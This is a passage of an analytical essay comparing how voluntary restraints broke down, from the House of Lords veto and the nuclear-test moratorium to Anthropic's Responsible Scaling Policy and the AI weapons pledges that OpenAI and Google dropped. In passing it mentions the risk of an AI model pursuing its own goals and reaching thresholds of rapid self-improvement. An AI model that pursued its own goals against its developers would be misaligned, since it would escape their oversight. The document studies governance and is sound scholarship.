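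In 1909 the Liberal chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for old-age pensions and warships. Most members of the House of Lords were Conservatives, and many owned large estates. On 30 November the Lords rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75. They said they were only withholding consent until voters had judged it in an election. The Conservative leader Lord Salisbury had claimed this right for the Lords decades earlier, mainly for ordinary bills, but Liberals had never accepted that it covered budgets.

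The House of Commons condemned the vote as "a breach of the Constitution", and the government called an election for January 1910. The Conservatives gained more than a hundred seats, but the Liberals stayed in office with the support of Labour and the Irish nationalists, and the Lords passed the budget in April.

The Irish nationalists had their own reason to go further, because the Lords had blocked self-government for Ireland in 1893. The Liberals proposed a law to limit the Lords' powers and won a second election in December 1910 with almost the same result. King George V had privately agreed to appoint enough new Liberal peers to pass the bill if necessary. Faced with that threat, the Lords passed the bill in August 1911 by 131 votes to 114.

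The Parliament Act 1911 gave the Lords one month to pass a "money bill", after which it could become law without their consent. It also replaced their veto over most other bills with a delay of about two years, which the old convention had never required. The act is narrower than the convention in one respect, because a money bill must deal only with taxation, spending and closely related matters. Many later budgets have not qualified because they contained something else, but the Lords still pass them by convention.

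### The nuclear-testing moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. No treaty bound them, and each had announced its own suspension, the American one initially for one year. In August 1959 the Soviet government said it would not test again unless the Western powers did. That December President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first.

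The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, a day or two after announcing its decision. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his weapons scientists in July to prepare. The Soviet government blamed Western threats during a crisis over Berlin, as well as tests by France, an American ally that had never joined the moratorium. The Soviet pledge had applied only while the Western powers also refrained from testing, so the French tests arguably gave it an exception, but the United States and Britain had not resumed testing.

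Diplomatic criticism had little effect. In October the United Nations General Assembly appealed to the Soviet Union not to explode a planned 50-megaton bomb, and the Soviet Union exploded it three days later. The more serious penalty was renewed testing by the United States, which resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion and atmospheric tests the following April. The threat of such retaliation supports restraint in the repeated game between rival firms, but here it had not been enough. In 1962 the world's nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

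Radioactive fallout from these tests reached people far away, some of it through milk. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty left underground tests legal, although the moratorium had covered them. Governments could detect an atmospheric explosion from abroad, but an underground one could look like an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty therefore covered only the tests that each side could check without entering the other's territory. It also replaced improvised excuses with a written clause that lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.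 France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

### Seagram and the liquor advertising ban

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. The decision has no documented history. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for their trade association said that distillers had offered the radio ban soon after Prohibition, when they were politically weak and grateful to have their licences back. Brewers and winemakers made no such promise.

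By 1996 sales of spirits had been falling for about 15 years. That March the distiller Seagram showed a whisky advertisement on cable television during a little-watched equestrian event, and in June it showed the same one on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996), Seagram said the distillers' own ban on such advertising penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions. Seagram was objecting to the ban itself, and there is no sign that the distillers had ever agreed to drop it if brewers advertised. The case therefore counts against the prediction that a breach will rely on an exception the restraint's supporters had allowed.

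Before Seagram ignored the ban, a smaller importer had already advertised on Spanish-language television without much controversy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. The ban lasted until Seagram broke it too. The larger company's decision did more to change what its rivals were willing to do.

Seagram faced public criticism but no penalty from its own industry. In November 1996, about five months after the Texas advertisement, the distillers' trade association voted unanimously to drop the ban for everyone, as the Roanoke Times reported. Two days later, in *The President's Radio Address*, President Clinton told the companies to "Get back on the ban", but none of the critics could make them.

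The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, was the most obvious place to look for a legal rule. In April 1997 Clinton wrote to its chairman asking for help. That July, its four commissioners split evenly on whether even to hold an inquiry, according to *FCC deadlocks on inquiry into liquor advertising on TV* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1997). The two opponents thought the subject belonged to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising. One of them, James Quello, wrote in a statement (FCC, 1997) that he might have supported an inquiry if the FTC had not already been investigating.

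The FTC did not propose a ban either. Two years later, in a report on self-regulation by alcohol companies, the FTC (1999) recommended that outsiders review whether companies followed their own advertising codes. It also wanted stricter limits on where they advertised, since the existing limits allowed ads where up to half the audience was under 21. A bill in Congress had stalled. First Amendment experts told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that Congress would find it hard to make the old ban compulsory.

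The main television networks had their own voluntary policies against liquor advertisements and kept them after the distillers gave up theirs. By April 1998, Seagram's advertisements had appeared in 51 local television markets and 119 radio markets, but ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox still refused them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Continue TV-Radio Advertising* (1998).

NBC accepted a Smirnoff vodka advertisement in December 2001. Doctors criticised the network and members of Congress threatened hearings, and the following March it abandoned its plan to carry more (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *NBC halts liquor ad plan*). NBC may have been easier to influence because it was a single company, depended on a government licence for each station it owned, and had many other advertisers. The two restraints covered the same advertisements, but Seagram's breach ended the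 rule only among its direct competitors, not among the companies they needed to broadcast their commercials.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a case of weak compliance, not a breach. No company openly renounced it, and its rules were so flexible that a breach would have been hard to prove.

The main American trade association for chemical companies set up Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox cite polls in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in which favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices.

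The programme prescribed practices but set no performance targets. Companies had to reduce waste continually, for example, but each chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but it had not expelled anyone for this.

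King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to belong to the programme.

Members' performance improved no faster than other companies'. In one analysis it improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safest conclusion is that they found no benefit from membership. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress that had nothing to do with the programme.

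In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later reached a similar conclusion with a better method. They argue that King and Lenox did not properly account for the kinds of companies that chose to join. A company that found it unusually hard to cut pollution might join to get advice, which would make the programme look worse than it was. So they predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for instance, might make the company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

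The data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did not reduce pollution relative to comparable plants owned by nonmembers. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, by 7 to 9%, which would cancel more than a year of the average 6% annual decline.

Nobody imposed a formal penalty for this. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have protected poor performers by acting as a "smoke screen". Without the programme, each company would have responded differently to public pressure, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Once they all adopted the same code, the worst companies looked much like the best. An AI developer's published safety framework could have a similar effect if outsiders can't check how the company applies it.

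The association then adopted a stricter voluntary programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The data in both pollution studies end too early to show whether this worked.

Nuclear power companies in the United States had a more effective arrangement. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected plants and could report its findings to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". They warn that the industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of legal action may not explain all of its success.

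### What led to a law

Broken restraints became law in 1911 and 1963, but not in the two American industries.

| Case | Who bore the cost | Who could write a rule afterwards | Whether rivals gained from a common rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | The elected government, which lost its budget | The same government, with the king's help | No; one side imposed it on the other | Parliament Act 1911 |
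| Nuclear testing | People exposed to fallout, and both superpowers | The governments that were testing | Yes | Treaty of 1963 |
| Liquor advertising | Young viewers, according to critics | Congress and regulators, who were divided | Distillers preferred no ban; brewers had never had one | Distillers abandoned the ban |
| Responsible Care | People exposed to pollution | Congress and regulators, but the industry acted itself | Yes, but each company could benefit without doing its share | Stricter voluntary programme |

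The Parliament Act fits well with the prediction that a broken restraint is codified once opponents of the breach hold power. The conditions for codification in 1947 also fit, since Republicans had just won Congress. The test-ban treaty does not. Khrushchev, who had broken the moratorium, was still in power and agreed to the treaty because the Soviet Union would benefit if the United States followed it too. So a restraint can become law because its supporters defeat whoever broke it, or because rivals find that they are all worse off without it.

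A powerful opponent in office was not enough to reverse a breach. Clinton was president when the distillers dropped their ban, and he objected within days, but he could not overrule the FCC's commissioners or make Congress pass a bill. Asquith's Liberals had no majority of their own in 1910, but they had allies who wanted to weaken the Lords for other reasons. Clinton had no comparable allies. The distillers had voted unanimously to drop the ban, so no rival company was left to demand that the government restore it.

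Whether the injured side could change the law explains the outcomes better than the amount of harm does. The Liberal government had lost the money it needed to govern and could propose a remedy itself. Pollution from chemical plants endangered health more directly than a rejected budget did, but the people living nearby depended on others to act for them, and without an obvious breach they had no single event to campaign about. Fallout, too, harmed people with little direct power, but the governments that could protect them also had strategic reasons to agree.

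The test-ban treaty was helped by the fact that breaches were easy to detect. But anyone with a television could also see a breach of the distillers' restraint, so ease of detection can't explain why that restraint ended without a law. A rule that treated all alcohol equally would have answered Seagram's complaint about beer and wine, but it would also have given brewers and winemakers a strong reason to oppose it, because they would have lost advertising they had always been free to buy.

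Both laws support the prediction that a written rule will be narrower than the restraint it replaces, at least in part. The Parliament Act left some budgets to convention, and the treaty allowed underground tests. The treaty probably allowed them because a ban on all tests would have required inspections, which the two governments had failed to agree on in almost five years of negotiation.

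## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Only the first four contain the promise to pause. Among AI developers' restraints, this promise is the closest parallel to the two-term custom. Its removal is easier to date because Anthropic changed the wording on a known day, while nobody can say exactly when politicians began to accept an emergency exception to the custom.

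### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic wrote the policy to prevent catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

| Level | What a model can do | What Anthropic promised |
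|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as giving weapons information too unreliable to use | Basic security, rules against misuse, and tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself | Security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to defeat; no release until expert testers had failed to get dangerous help |
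| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | A definition before Anthropic trained any ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It committed, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe.

The tests were meant to warn Anthropic before a model became dangerous. The company would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning line at one-sixth of the dangerous level, so a model just below the line could grow fourfold before the next test and still reach only two-thirds of that level. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model had already passed the dangerous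 level, the company would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

### How the exception widened

The first version had a narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only if AI would help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

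Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not lower a model's safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, also dealt with competitors in a footnote, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

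This exception no longer depended on a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, and it did not require Anthropic to consult a government first. Anthropic left the exception out of the list of notable changes at the end of the document. In the same list, the company said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

The idea of a competitor exception was older than the second version. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, helped the testing organisation METR develop the general idea of policies like Anthropic's in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reproduces METR's original advice, which allowed a developer to continue if the danger from others was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell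 its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment on if-then commitments suggested a similar "escape clause".

So the exception appeared in its supporters' own words well before February 2026, as the second prediction requires. It also became easier to use, because Anthropic's 2024 footnote omitted METR's condition that a developer try everything else first.

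### Smaller lapses and revisions

When Anthropic published the second version, it admitted that it had not fully kept to the first. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had not used basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the promised sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models significantly less safe. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

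In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups. Less than two months later it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, though it had still not fully defined ASL-4. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights.

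These changes may have been sensible. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees contributed little to the biological risk that ASL-3 was meant to address. But the company made both changes shortly before the requirements would have applied, when a company has the strongest reason to decide that a requirement is unnecessary.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do this. It said that the ability was getting harder to rule out and that the decision depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have required a pause, because the necessary security was already in place. It would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the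 risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 2.2 (2025) had still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 does not contain that commitment.

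| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Use temporary measures that are equally strong, or withdraw the model; pause training of models at least as capable | No general promise to pause |
| Protection against theft by foreign states | Required for the most dangerous abilities, with details to follow | Recommended for the whole industry |
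| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Competitors without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements | Anthropic starts with lower requirements and raises them in certain situations |
| Public reports | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific goals that are not binding |

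Under the recommendations for the industry, a developer at the highest threshold should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the developer's model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A Risk Report must cover every model Anthropic has released, as well as unreleased models that it uses internally and considers significantly more dangerous. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults about its policy.

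Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average speed of 2018 to 2024, into one year. No Anthropic model met that standard in February 2026. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms, but Anthropic chooses who they are.

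Anthropic kept a limited form of the pause. It will delay development if it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but might not delay.

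In the model of two rival firms, Anthropic's old policy resembled a company that starts by holding back and may stop holding back if its rival races. Under the new policy, a company without a clear lead starts by racing and holds back once it has strong evidence that its rivals are holding back. If every company adopted this rule, each could wait indefinitely for the others to hold back first. Anthropic hopes to prevent this by publishing goals and reports that show competitors what it is doing.

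### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and did not restore the general promise.

- **Version 3.1** (2 April) clarified that AI would have to double the overall pace of AI progress, and not just researchers' productivity, to cross the highest threshold. Anthropic also stated that it was free to pause when the policy did not require it.
- **Version 3.2** (29 April) allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers.
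- **Version 3.3** (26 May) rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It now asks whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.
- **Version 3.4** (8 July) changed the highest threshold again. It also let Anthropic limit completely uncensored Risk Reports to 200 or more employees, where it had promised them to all staff with ordinary clearance.

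The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy does not cover. This statement of intention leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

The changes to the highest threshold matter because crossing it triggers the outside review and the commitments about competitors. Since July, Anthropic has not counted the threshold as crossed if AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate of progress stays the same. Anthropic says it made the change because it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, a company that keeps redefining a threshold as its models approach it could weaken the rule without breaking it. Chafetz and Pozen describe the same process in politics.

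### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and Anthropic had more powerful models by the time such studies finished. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence this uncertain would not do so.

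The political climate had also turned against regulation. Governments were prioritizing economic growth and competition in AI. Anthropic saw little federal progress on safety in the United States, though it counted the new state and European laws on safety frameworks as a success.

Finally, one company alone might not be able to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

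In the new policy, Anthropic added the argument that if careful companies paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would "set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The ambiguity of the tests is a good reason to change how Anthropic measures danger. By itself it is a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the old policy required the company to assume that a model was dangerous if it could not show otherwise. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it adopted ASL-3 safeguards at what it called a reasonable cost. The case for dropping the pause rests mostly on the argument about competitors. That argument depends on whether Anthropic's staying at the front makes the world safer, which the company asserts in its policy documents without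 much evidence.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky was giving his own views, which were more enthusiastic than the official announcement. He had pushed for the change for about a year and did not regret the end of the old policy. He said the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws and was not a response to the political climate, which had been unfavourable for some time.

Karnofsky argues that the policy was mainly meant to make companies work harder on safety, try out rules that governments might adopt, and build agreement about the risks, rather than to produce a voluntary pause. It had some success with the first aim. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons, which required many departments to cooperate. Karnofsky doubts they would have cooperated without this policy or one much like it.

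ASL-4 had the opposite effect. People generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from foreign governments, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products so much that the result would be similar. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. The prospect of a pause also put pressure on the people assessing the risks, since they knew that declaring a model had crossed the threshold would lead to one.

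He also thinks that Anthropic would achieve little by pausing alone. The company may be unable for a long time either to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. If it paused then, many people would think it was raising a false alarm. He accepts that a lone pause might someday be the best way to warn people, but he doesn't want the company to commit to one in advance.

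Karnofsky's account is useful evidence for the prediction that a restraint lasts until a strong actor gains more by abandoning it, because he describes what Anthropic's leaders expected while the old policy still applied. He says keeping the promise had been manageable at ASL-3 and looked extremely burdensome at ASL-4. But he wrote this the day the new policy came out, when he had a strong reason to make the old one look unworkable.

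### The critics' case

Not all critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it. Zvi quoted his complaint that Anthropic had benefited from a promise and should be held responsible for breaking it.

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that none had said it applied only if competitors made similar promises. He also pointed to an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had scolded a critic for doubting when the company would pause. Hubinger had said the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold.

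Hubinger replied that the conditions had indeed been clear and that he had never said Anthropic would not change them. Habryka thought this made the word "commitment" meaningless, because a company that can change the conditions at any time will pause only if its leaders want to. Another commenter said people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure. Some had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true, but he was surprised by how few specific examples people had given.

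Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Zvi quotes, conceded more. He wrote that much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part, and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. His account is stronger evidence than the critics' recollections, because he was criticising his employer and himself while defending the new policy.

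Zvi's most important objection to the policy itself is that version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, unless it has a clear lead or its competitors all have strong safeguards. The 2024 exception applied if a competitor had crossed such a threshold or was about to. Zvi also expects the change to leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. But he gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly rewriting the rules before a release.

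Williams and Freund, writing on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were critical at first but became more favourable. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Announcing a pause would have sent governments a costly and therefore believable signal, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they think it gave up less than it seemed to.

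They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because the exception would have tempted the company to understate the danger it was adding. But version 3.0 does not remove that temptation. Anthropic can still justify a release by comparing itself with competitors, although it now has to publish the comparison and get its board's approval.

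Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it. Their overall verdict depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and on whether competitors copy the new reports or only the weaker commitments.

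Most of the press described the change as a retreat. Zvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments" and thinks it leaves a lot out but is not wrong. TIME reported that the company was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

### Breach or revision

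Anthropic revised rather than broke its promise in February 2026, because by its own assessment no model had yet reached a level that required safeguards the company lacked. Its late and incomplete tests in 2024 were minor breaches that did not involve the pause.

The first version of the policy arguably limited how Anthropic could change it. Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental" and mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken this as a promise not to do what Anthropic did in 2026. But the second version's rules for changing the policy contain neither statement and require only that the board approve changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic made the policy easier to loosen before loosening it, and neither step clearly broke the rules in force at the time.

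The distinction matters less to someone who took a job at Anthropic because its staff said it would pause. That person relied on the staff's statements, and amending a document could not release the staff from them. Such a person can fairly call this a broken promise, even though the company did not breach its policy.

The timing also makes the revision look more like a breach, because Anthropic changed its promise when its leaders thought they might have to act on it within two years. If Roosevelt had been able to rewrite the two-term custom in 1938, nobody would have thought it had restrained him much. Anthropic's promise still had some effect, since it led the company to build its ASL-3 safeguards. But a promise that its maker can withdraw as the sacrifice approaches gives little assurance about the cases that require a large sacrifice, which are the ones where people most wanted assurance.

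### Anthropic and Roosevelt

Roosevelt broke the custom and justified it with an emergency, which some of the custom's supporters had long accepted as an exception. Anthropic never used its exception. It based a new policy on the reasoning behind the exception, that restraint makes no sense if rivals do not share it, before any rival had met the old conditions. The case therefore only partly supports the prediction about exceptions. Anthropic used a familiar justification but applied it to a danger it expected, while Roosevelt could point to a war that had already started.

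Anthropic was more open than Roosevelt when it changed its policy. Roosevelt kept silent until his party had arranged to draft him, whereas Anthropic published its new policy with its reasons and kept the old versions online. It was less open beforehand. Thomas says that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Four months later the company published version 2.2, which still included its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. That version also included the competitor exception, but in a footnote.

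Roosevelt and Anthropic both faced only mild consequences at first. Roosevelt won 38 states. Anthropic received hostile headlines and lost the trust of some people who had believed its commitments, but it did not restore its promise. Roosevelt's opponents eventually changed the Constitution, but that took more than ten years, so it is too early to say that Anthropic will face milder consequences than he did.

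### What the documents can't show about motive

Anthropic might have dropped the promise because it sincerely believed that a lone pause would make the world more dangerous, or because it would have lost customers, staff and investors by pausing. A company with either motive would have published much the same document, since both lead to the argument that careful developers must stay at the front. People can also have both motives, and may not know which one moved them.

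The published accounts do not fully agree on the reasons for the change. The official announcement lists the political climate among the main reasons, while Karnofsky says it did not prompt the change. People often support the same decision for different reasons, so this disagreement isn't evidence of dishonesty, but it does mean we can't tell from the announcement which argument persuaded the board.

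Commenters on LessWrong also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders had a large financial interest in the company's growth. When another critic suggested that the pause commitment might have helped Anthropic raise money from investors who cared about safety, Thomas declined to discuss the company's fundraising. A financial interest does not prove a motive, but it is a reason to want evidence from internal documents. The drafts and board papers from January 2025 onwards would help, particularly if they showed how much the company expected a pause to cost.

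Anthropic's later conduct can provide some of that evidence. Zvi has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself. It would also count in Anthropic's favour if the company campaigned seriously for regulation that bound both itself and its competitors, though less strongly, because a leading company can profit from rules that smaller ones struggle to meet.

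## Other pledges by AI developers, dropped and kept

Other AI developers dropped public restraints before Anthropic did, and at least one of them also cited competition. In January 2024, OpenAI lifted a ban on military uses of its products, and in February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build weapons. Other restraints have held. Less than six months after Anthropic removed its promise to pause, OpenAI paused some of its own work under a similar promise.

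### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The company then rewrote the page, removing the general ban on military use but still forbidding customers to use its products to hurt people or develop weapons. OpenAI did not announce the change. The public learned of it two days later from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

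OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said the company wanted broad principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". He added in a later email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason better explains the change, because OpenAI could have made the page easier to read without lifting the ban.

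Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not work directly on weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, said the old policy had clearly prohibited military use, while the new one stressed flexibility and obeying the law. OpenAI faced no visible sanction beyond such criticism.

The ban may have had little effect while it was in force. In 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by January 2024 some custom versions of ChatGPT suggested that American military staff were already using the product for paperwork. That would fit Chafetz and Pozen's view that rules more often lose force through lax interpretation than through open defiance.

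### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

When Google published its principles for AI in 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. He also named four kinds of application the company would not pursue. Days earlier, Google had confirmed that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold Google to its word.

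On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with three general principles. The table compares the old and new editions of Google's *AI Principles*.

| What Google said in 2018 it would not pursue | What the 2025 edition has instead |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | A similar test of benefits against risks |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | Nothing specific |
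| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
| Technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights | Human oversight and checks to keep AI in line with international law and human rights |

Google announced the change near the end of *Responsible AI*, a post about its annual report. The post did not mention weapons or surveillance. It explained that billions of people now used AI and that governments and standards bodies had published common guidelines for it. It also described a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should win it and that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security.

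The argument about competition and national security explains why Google stopped ruling out weapons better than the spread of AI does. The spread of AI is a good reason to update general principles, but a company can refuse to design weapons however many people use its other products. The timing also suggests, but doesn't prove, a political motive. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune, noted that the change came just weeks after Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

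Google had always reserved the right to revise its principles. Pichai promised in 2018 to adapt the company's approach as it learned, and the old edition of the principles stated that the list "may evolve". But neither statement made an exception for competition between countries, so the case counts against the prediction that whoever abandons a restraint will rely on an exception its supporters had already allowed. The pledge still lasted more than six years, longer than any AI developer's safety framework has existed.

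### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework, whose first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 2023. That version rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below. Neither rule had an exception for what competitors did.

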